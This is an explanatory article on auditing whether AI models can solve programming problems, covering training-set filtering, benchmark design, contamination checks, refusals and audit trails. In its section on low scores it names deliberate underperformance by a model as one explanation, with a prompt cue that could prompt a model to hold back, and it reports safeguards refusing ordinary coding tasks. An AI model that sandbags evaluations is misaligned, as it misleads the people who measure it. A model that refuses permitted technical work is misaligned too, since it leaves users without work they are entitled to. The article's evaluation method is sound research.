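Builders of training sets often drop problems that a model always or never solves, because the model learns little from them in reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. If all 8 pass or all 8 fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

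If each attempt at a problem passes with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both passes and failures is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This is more than 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and 8% when p is 0.01. Dropping problems with p near 0 or 1 therefore saves computation.

But a pass rate doesn't show why a problem is hard, and most of the sampled SWE-Gym tasks that a small model never solved had faulty tests. In the same November 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues checked whether dropping the never-solved tasks was enough to improve training. They trained the model on different sets of 512 tasks and tested it on two benchmarks from other projects:

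| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Auditing the tests produced an overall gain, but replacing the never-solved tasks did not. Each score is an average of three training runs, which varied by one to three points, so the small differences may be noise. The advantage of the audited tasks is less likely to be noise, because every run on them improved more, averaged over the two benchmarks, than every run on the original tasks.

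The filter failed because it removed the flawed tasks that mattered least. Dropping never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks, but only 4% of the groups of attempts at flawed tasks that had mixed results. The model sometimes solved the remaining flawed tasks and kept learning the wrong thing from them. One such task asks for a deprecation warning without specifying the wording, but its test requires the original developer's exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that happened to use that sentence passed, and four others failed only because they didn't.

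The filter can also discard useful tasks. Eight straight failures are consistent with a p as high as 0.31, and the model did earn rewards during training on some of the audited tasks it had never solved. A builder who has checked the tests may therefore want to keep some never-solved tasks.

### Selecting hard problems for a benchmark

A benchmark builder may want problems that most models fail but that are still solvable. For the Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues selected tasks that at least two of five model families failed. This gave 54 candidates, and expert reviewers removed three. Each of the remaining 51 had at least one successful run, which is evidence that the tasks aren't broken.

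The Hard split separates systems more clearly than the full benchmark, though it still doesn't separate the top four. Scores range from 87.2% to 99.4% on all 642 tasks and from 52.9% to 98.0% on the Hard split. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash perform about equally on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30.

A rule based on a few failures can also select problems that are only moderately hard. If five models each solved a task 90% of the time and tried it once, there would be an 8% chance that at least two failed. Dan and colleagues also edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after selecting them, which may have made some of them easier.

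Other benchmarks need easy problems. Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% for tests that check whether an agent can still do what it used to do, so that a drop signals a fault. It recommends that tests of new capabilities start with a low pass rate, which leaves room for improvement. As agents improve, problems from the capability tests can move to the first group.

### Audits in teaching

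Universities that already grade homework automatically can audit it on a large scale. In *Tackling Students' Coding Assignments with LLMs*, Dingle and Kruliš (2024) submitted model-written solutions to the system that automatically grades student work at Charles University in Prague. They used 559 exercises in ten programming languages, all recently solved by at least one student. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, solved 38.5% of them with one attempt and over 55% when the best of five attempts counted.

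Many teachers there give partial credit and require 70% of the homework points to pass an introductory course. Dingle and Kruliš therefore also recorded the highest share of tests that any of the five programs passed. By this measure, GPT-4 averaged 86% on first-semester exercises, enough to pass, but less than 50% by the fourth semester. The 70% cut-off is useful because it comes from the course's rules. However, it applies to a whole set of assignments, so a student submitting the model's programs could pass even if the model failed several assignments.

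Salim, Yang and colleagues got a very different result the same year in *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation* (2024). They tested five models on assignments from the University of Arizona, and none fully solved any problem from the first programming course. They suggest several reasons, including diagrams the models couldn't read and strict requirements for names and output. GPT-3.5 also refused seven of the problems on academic integrity grounds. So the low pass rate may have had as much to do with the format of the assignments as with the programming.

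Both results are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 audit of quantum programming homework, all 50 sessions passed on each of three assignments. This puts the 95% lower limit on p, the probability of a pass, at 0.94 for each assignment, so almost any reasonable cut-off would class all three as solvable.

By 2025 some educators assumed that models could solve ordinary introductory exercises and were redesigning the exercises. In *Probing the Unknown*, Denny, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 students in Auckland deliberately vague problems, such as "find the first vowel in a string". For "pear", the expected answer is "a", because "first" means first in the alphabet. Students could discover this by submitting test inputs and seeing the expected outputs.

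A model that received only the statement would probably fail such a problem, but that failure would be weak evidence of whether students could use the model to solve it. A student can submit the test inputs and paste the results into a chat, so a fair audit would give the model the same access.

### Audits in hiring

An employer may care more about whether an applicant can add anything to a model's work than about whether the model can pass the test alone. Hume applied this standard to Anthropic's take-home test, which asks candidates to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible. Anthropic allowed candidates to use AI tools, so a model's success alone didn't make the test useless. But by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by leaving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

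Claude Opus 4.5 later reached the passing score for the revised test in under an hour. Hume considered requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone, but worried that they would spend the two hours trying to catch up with it, when their best strategy might have been just to watch Claude work.

While looking for a replacement, Hume tried a problem about rearranging data in memory. Claude Opus 4.5 made some progress but missed the best solution, so the problem seemed suitable. But the model solved the problem when Hume gave it more time to think, so an employer needs a best-effort score.

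Hume finally chose a set of unusual programming puzzles. Colleagues first confirmed that people could still outperform Claude on them, and early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. This kind of threshold requires human results as well as the model's, so it takes more work to set than a pass rate, but it is closer to the employer's decision.

### The objection that any cut-off is arbitrary

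A cut-off of 0.3 gives opposite labels to problems with p of 0.29 and 0.31, even though no one would notice the difference in practice. Like HackerRank's yes-or-no flag, the label also doesn't show how far a problem is from the cut-off.

One response is to use more labels. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. This avoids the need for a cut-off, but the labels depend on the number of runs. A problem with p at 0.9 has a 73% chance of being solved on every run when there are three runs, but only 12% when there are twenty.

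It is better to report the estimate of p with its interval and let each user choose a cut-off, so that a teacher and an employer can draw different conclusions from the same audit. Reporting the number of passes and attempts also lets users calculate pass@k or pass^k for their own k.

The user still has to decide, though, and if they choose a cut-off after seeing the results, they can easily pick one that gives the answer they prefer. Someone filtering thousands of problems also can't consider each interval. The auditor can deal with both difficulties by fixing a cut-off in advance, publishing the full result and showing whether the verdict changes at other cut-offs.

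*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, tests how its pass threshold affects the ranking of models. It scores each attempt and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. Changing the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking by pass^3 mostly unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89, but at a threshold of 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74. The verdict on a single task can change even when the ranking doesn't, so an auditor of one problem should check whether its verdict holds at different thresholds.

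For the meeting-room problem, the report could read, "12 of 20 attempts passed, which gives a 95% interval for p of 0.36 to 0.81. The problem is solvable at a cut-off of 0.3, undecided at 0.5, and not solvable at 0.9."

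## What one model's score on one date can and cannot show

The meeting-room report supports only the claim that the model passed this version of the hidden tests at about the reported rate, on the date of the audit and under the stated configuration. The twenty attempts alone are not enough to conclude that the model can handle scheduling problems in general, that the problem is easy, or that next year's model will pass too.

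### What else can produce a high score

A model can pass because it works out a solution, because it remembers one, because the problem statement reveals the solution, or because the tests accept wrong programs. Memory is the hardest to rule out, since a memorized program passes the same tests as an original one. The pass count therefore cannot show contamination, which is the presence of a problem or its solution in the training data.

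OpenAI also looked for contamination in the February 2026 audit that found so many flawed SWE-bench Verified tasks. It had become suspicious because its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, require a new parameter named edit_only, which the problem statement never explicitly requests. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

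OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's statement, tests and original fix, and let it vary its prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply added. For the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer in its prompts.

All three models reproduced details of some of the fixes from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix changed and quoted a comment from the code verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the pattern that the fix uses to check usernames. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of a task's description, wrote the condition that the fix adds to stop a login early if the username or password is missing.

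GPT-5.2's answer was less exact than OpenAI suggests. The model put the condition before the code that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address, so its version would reject a login that supplies the username that way. It would probably have put the condition in the right place if it had seen the project's code.

This is strong evidence that models from three companies had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many points contamination adds to a score, because OpenAI published examples without saying what share of the tasks each model knew. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

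An auditor can test whether a model has seen a problem by giving it the first line and asking for the rest. A model that recites the text has almost certainly seen the problem, but one that can't may still have learned the solution from another source.

For a common problem, the auditor can assume contamination. The meeting-room problem resembles a well-known interview exercise, so any current model has probably seen many solutions. A more useful check is to change one rule so that the standard solution fails. For example, the auditor could require ten minutes of cleaning in each room after a meeting. The new problem is barely harder, because a correct program only has to add ten minutes to every end time, but a memorized program gives wrong answers.

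If 11 of 20 candidates passed the altered version in the invented audit, the result would be close enough to the original 12 to suggest that the model isn't just reciting. If only 2 passed, luck would be a poor explanation for the drop. A fall to 7 would be ambiguous, because a drop at least that large happens about one time in ten even when the two problems are equally hard for the model.

In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) rewrote textbook problems on a larger scale. They had a language model disguise 24 problems by changing the setting, removing textbook terms and stating limits indirectly. The reference solution still had to produce the stated outputs, and a separate model had to pass the basic tests to show that the rewrite was still solvable.

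The researchers then compared twelve models on the original problems and the final rewrites. Average success fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems with known fast algorithms, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large input. On one of the easier problems, it fell from 99.0% to 46.7%.

Lost familiarity probably explains some of that drop, but not all of it. The system kept rewriting each problem until four other models had failed or it reached a limit of ten rounds, so it selected for statements that models misread for any reason. The rewrites are also long, averaging 378 words. Many failures had little to do with algorithms. Crashes caused 44.1% of the failed test cases on the NP-complete problems, and across both groups nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or cut-off code. An auditor who rewords a problem should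 therefore settle on a faithful version before any model attempts it.

New problems are another check, because a model can't have memorized a problem written after its training data was collected. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a benchmark of originally written tasks instead of solved issues. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. The order was reversed on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a report published with a new model). Opus 4.8 may have benefited on the older benchmark from fixes it had memorized or fixes it fetched during the run. DeepSWE also has shorter prompts and longer solutions, so the two benchmarks differ in more than age.

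Comparisons with private code are hard to interpret for the same reason. Morph, a software vendor, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 51.5% on a set from companies' private code. Contamination could cause that gap, but the private tasks may also be harder. The altered meeting-room problem is a cleaner test because only one rule changes.

A statement that gives the solution away is easier to detect. One SWE-Bench Pro statement, from the email program Tutanota, specified which block of code to change in which function. Dan and colleagues rewrote it to describe only the errors that the program must raise. An auditor can delete any sentence about method and run the model again. But reviewers tend to see leaks where there are none. Of the 45 tasks whose flags the engineers rejected, 26 had been flagged for giving away the solution. To check for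 weak tests, an auditor can try to break the programs that passed.

### What else can produce a low score

A low score has at least five possible explanations, and each has its own check:

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't solve the problem | Make more attempts with better tools and prompts | It keeps failing, while another model writes a correct program |
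| The statement is unclear | Read the failed programs against the statement | Several follow a reasonable reading |
| The model made too little effort | Raise the effort setting and the token limit | The pass rate rises |
| The model refused | Count the refusals, then reword any harmless phrase that may have caused them | Refusals disappear and passes rise |
| The model underperformed deliberately | Remove signs of a test and any stated reason to fail | The pass rate rises although the problem is the same |

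When a problem statement is unclear, several strong models can all fail the task, and their failure can look like inability. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. No setup had solved 18 of them before the repairs, but all the leading systems solved 15 afterwards.

Refusals can be common in ordinary technical work. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and the model's safeguards stopped it in 20.9% of the trials. Claude Opus 4.8 finished those trials, so the reported score of 84.3% includes both models' work. If Anthropic had counted those trials as failures, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%.

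Deliberate underperformance is the hardest explanation to test, because a model that holds back produces ordinary-looking wrong programs however many times the auditor runs it. A prompt can give the model a reason to hold back, for instance by mentioning that the auditor will withdraw any problem the model solves, so the auditor should leave such remarks out.

A company can also lower a model's performance on purpose. Anthropic's first safeguards against using Claude Mythos 5 to develop other language models changed the model's capabilities while it was running. An auditor with a problem in that field would probably have seen worse programs without any refusals. Anthropic has since replaced those safeguards with a system that forwards such requests to a weaker model. Auditing the same problem with a model from another company is a sensible precaution.

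### Why "not solved" expires first

A correct program written by a model remains proof that the model could solve the problem. A verdict of "not solved" applies only to the models and harnesses that someone has tried.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro show how quickly such verdicts can become outdated. In the first results from Scale Labs, the research group behind the benchmark, the top models were OpenAI's GPT-5 at 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 23.1%. OpenAI noted in July 2026 that the best score had risen to 80.3% in eight months. A verdict that the unsolved tasks were beyond AI would have been wrong about most of them within a year.

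Some of that 57-point rise may not have required a better model. Wombatech reproduces Scale's June 2026 leaderboard, where GPT-5 at high effort scores 41.8%, 18.5 points more than at launch. That gain is about a third of the rise. Scale had changed the harness for some entries by then. The cause of GPT-5's gain is unclear, but better settings might have produced it from the start.

The newest models have scored higher. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that tracks published results, lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Both scores come from Anthropic and are averages of five trials.

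A score of 93.0% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. In OpenAI's agent-assisted review, about 23% of the tasks had faults that could make a good solution fail. Fable 5.2 failed only 7%, so if Anthropic used the same tasks, the model must have passed most of the broken ones. We can't tell from the score alone whether it guessed the unstated details, remembered them, or the reviewers were too strict.

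Repairing the tasks raised scores as well. LLM Reference lists 79.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the original benchmark in July. On the version that Dan and colleagues repaired, the same model solved all but four of 642 tasks (99.4%). The two setups were different and the repaired version leaves out 89 tasks, but many of the July failures probably came from flawed tasks. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that memory could still account for part of the 99.4%, because the projects and their fixes are older than the models.

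A newer model can fail problems that older models solved. On SvelteBench, a benchmark for code written with the web framework Svelte, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 have a perfect pass@1, while the newer Opus 5.5 scores 93.3%. Most scores on the benchmark differ by multiples of about 1.1 points, which suggests 90 attempts per model, so Opus 5.5 may have failed six times. Luck could explain some of those failures, but a teacher who needs to know how often the current model succeeds can't rely on an audit of its predecessor.

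### One name, several behaviors

The same underlying model can have different success rates under different safeguards. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the June tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, nearly 4 points more than Fable 5. Refusals probably explain most of the difference.

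A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. The announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* include an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced the number of harmless requests they blocked. A programming problem about gene sequences could therefore have become more solvable after the update. According to another announcement, access to Fable 5 "has been restored", so some auditors could not have repeated their tests for a time.

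A model's score can also depend on which company or machine runs it. SvelteBench lists Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B at 100% when run through Google and at 93.3% when run as a compressed copy on a local machine. The compression stores most of the model's numbers in about four bits each, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Different default settings or luck may also have contributed to the gap. An audit should record who hosted the model and, if it is open-weight, the format in which it ran.

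An auditor who requests a dated build of a model avoids being moved to a newer one without notice. SvelteBench, for example, has separate entries for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and for a build of it labeled 1017, apparently after its date. The company can still change the safeguards or default settings around a dated build, or withdraw it.

An auditor who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can keep the files with the software that ran them and repeat the audit years later. A checksum, a short code computed from the files' contents, will confirm that they haven't changed. This works only for open-weight models, and the strongest models aren't among them.

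With a hosted model, the auditor can rerun a few fixed problems from time to time and watch for changes. Small differences mean little, since Anthropic and the maintainers of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard got 83% and 81% when they ran GPT-5.5 with the same harness and effort setting. Larger changes are easy to miss with few attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in p from 0.6 to 0.4, an auditor needs about 100 attempts before the change and 100 after it.

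### From one problem to similar problems

Two problems can look almost the same and differ greatly in difficulty. Sayeedi and colleagues built their benchmark from such pairs. In one pair, the program must color the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same color. With two colors, the program can alternate between them as it moves along the connections, but the problem is NP-complete with three.

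GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, solved 100% of the two-color statements and 52.4% of the three-color ones. Across all twelve pairs, the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B averaged 75.5% on the easier problems and 21.2% on the harder ones. Slow programs were a minor cause of failure. Increasing the time limit from 1 second to 10 raised the average on the harder problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. The figures for individual problems are rough, because each model wrote one program per statement and many statements are rewrites of one another.

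A model that passes the meeting-room problem might fail a version in which each meeting can use only certain rooms, since that version may need a different algorithm. To make a claim about scheduling problems in general, the auditor has to test a sample of them.

### From difficulty for models to difficulty for people

A problem that is easy for a model can be hard for a person. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. An engineer who didn't remember Django's release notes, for example, would have had little reason to add a parameter named edit_only. The reverse happens too, and Hume found that people still outperformed Claude on the unusual puzzles that Anthropic adopted for hiring.

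An auditor who wants to know how hard a problem is for students has to test it on students. Theoretical difficulty is also an unreliable guide to how hard a problem is for models. In tests by Sayeedi and colleagues, models averaged 64.4% on an NP-complete matching problem and only 26.7% on a coloring problem that has a fast but intricate algorithm.

### From passing tests to useful work

Models that solve nearly every task on one benchmark can do much worse on work that engineers have specified and graded more like real changes. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, collected 100 change requests that practicing engineers wrote for large open-source projects. The graders award partial credit, but they also include faults for which a maintainer would refuse to accept the change. Three models have scores on both this benchmark and the repaired SWE-Bench Pro:

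| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 40.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on ExpertCrowd-SWE, at 67.3%. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five of its runs.

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code from working companies, including changes to billing and tax calculations. Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, however, so this score is weak evidence of how well the model handles company code in general.

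The comparison shows that a score near 100% on one set of tests doesn't guarantee success on realistic work. It doesn't show that half of all passing programs are useless. Pigott selected the tasks because they were difficult for current models, which lowers the scores. The requests are also brief, with a median of 148 words for a reference solution that changes 471 lines, so the models have more to work out.

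Someone who would use or maintain the program can judge usefulness more directly by reviewing the candidates that passed. For the meeting-room problem, that person might check whether the code is readable and how it handles a meeting that ends before it starts, neither of which the hidden tests cover.

### The case for an audit trail

Many published scores don't include enough information to make these checks. Of the 25 highest SWE-Bench Pro scores on LLM Reference, 13 have no recorded harness, and five more list only Anthropic's standard configuration. Two others come from a version of the benchmark that Alibaba's Qwen team had corrected, so neighboring scores may differ because the tasks do.

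Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The publisher of a score would have to describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to prevent leaks and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks too.

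Ganhotra's main reason is that employers use these scores to choose tools and reorganize teams, often without knowing about the flaws. The developers know more about the flaws than they publish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorized, and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 remained when those problems were excluded. But the blogger ddxgz objects in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic didn't identify the flagged problems or report the score without them. OpenAI similarly published its findings about SWE-Bench Pro without a verdict for each task, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders can't recalculate other models' scores.

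Companies can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that one company privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Picking the best variant inflates the score, just as reporting the best of several setups does, so an audit trail should include unpublished runs.

Full disclosure could spoil the benchmark, because published tests and solutions can end up in training data. Pigott released 24 of the 100 tasks and kept the other 76 private for this reason. A publisher can still release the counts, settings and review results, and let an outside reviewer inspect the private tests. Checking a large benchmark can take hundreds of hours, which may justify a lighter rule for small research groups, but hardly for a company that uses the score in its marketing.

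### What to record for one problem

For a single problem, the record fits on a page. The invented meeting-room audit might publish this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact build, hosting company, and whether another model could take over after a refusal |
| Dates | First and last attempt |
| Configuration | Full prompt, settings, effort, tools, harness, sandbox, and limits on tokens, time and memory |
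| Statement | Version 2, which allows touching meetings to share a room |
| Tests | Version 2, which adds the 1,111 small inputs and the 200,000 overlapping meetings |
| Counts | 12 passes in 20 attempts, with no attempts left out |
| Interval | 0.36 to 0.81 (exact, 95%) |
| Verdicts | 12 accepted, 5 wrong answers, 3 over the time limit |
| Threshold | Solvable at a cut-off of 0.3, fixed in advance |
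| Checks | Reference solution passes, empty answer fails, brute-force solution agrees with the reference |
| Altered problem | 11 passes in 20 attempts with ten minutes of cleaning |

The auditor should also keep the model's original replies and the grading code. For larger audits, it is useful to reproduce a published result before testing anything new. CAIS did this by running GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's harness to check its own setup against OpenAI's figures. It also published its hardware details.

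### When to run the audit again

An audit needs new attempts when the problem statement, prompt, harness or model changes, or after an update to safeguards that might affect the problem. A solution appearing online is another reason to repeat the audit, especially if the model can search the web.

A problem judged "not solved" needs a new audit whenever a stronger model or a better harness comes out, while one judged "solved" needs a new audit mainly when the exact success rate matters or when someone finds a bug in a program that passed. Dan and colleagues also recommend investigating any failure on a task that all recent systems solve, because the product around the model may have caused it.
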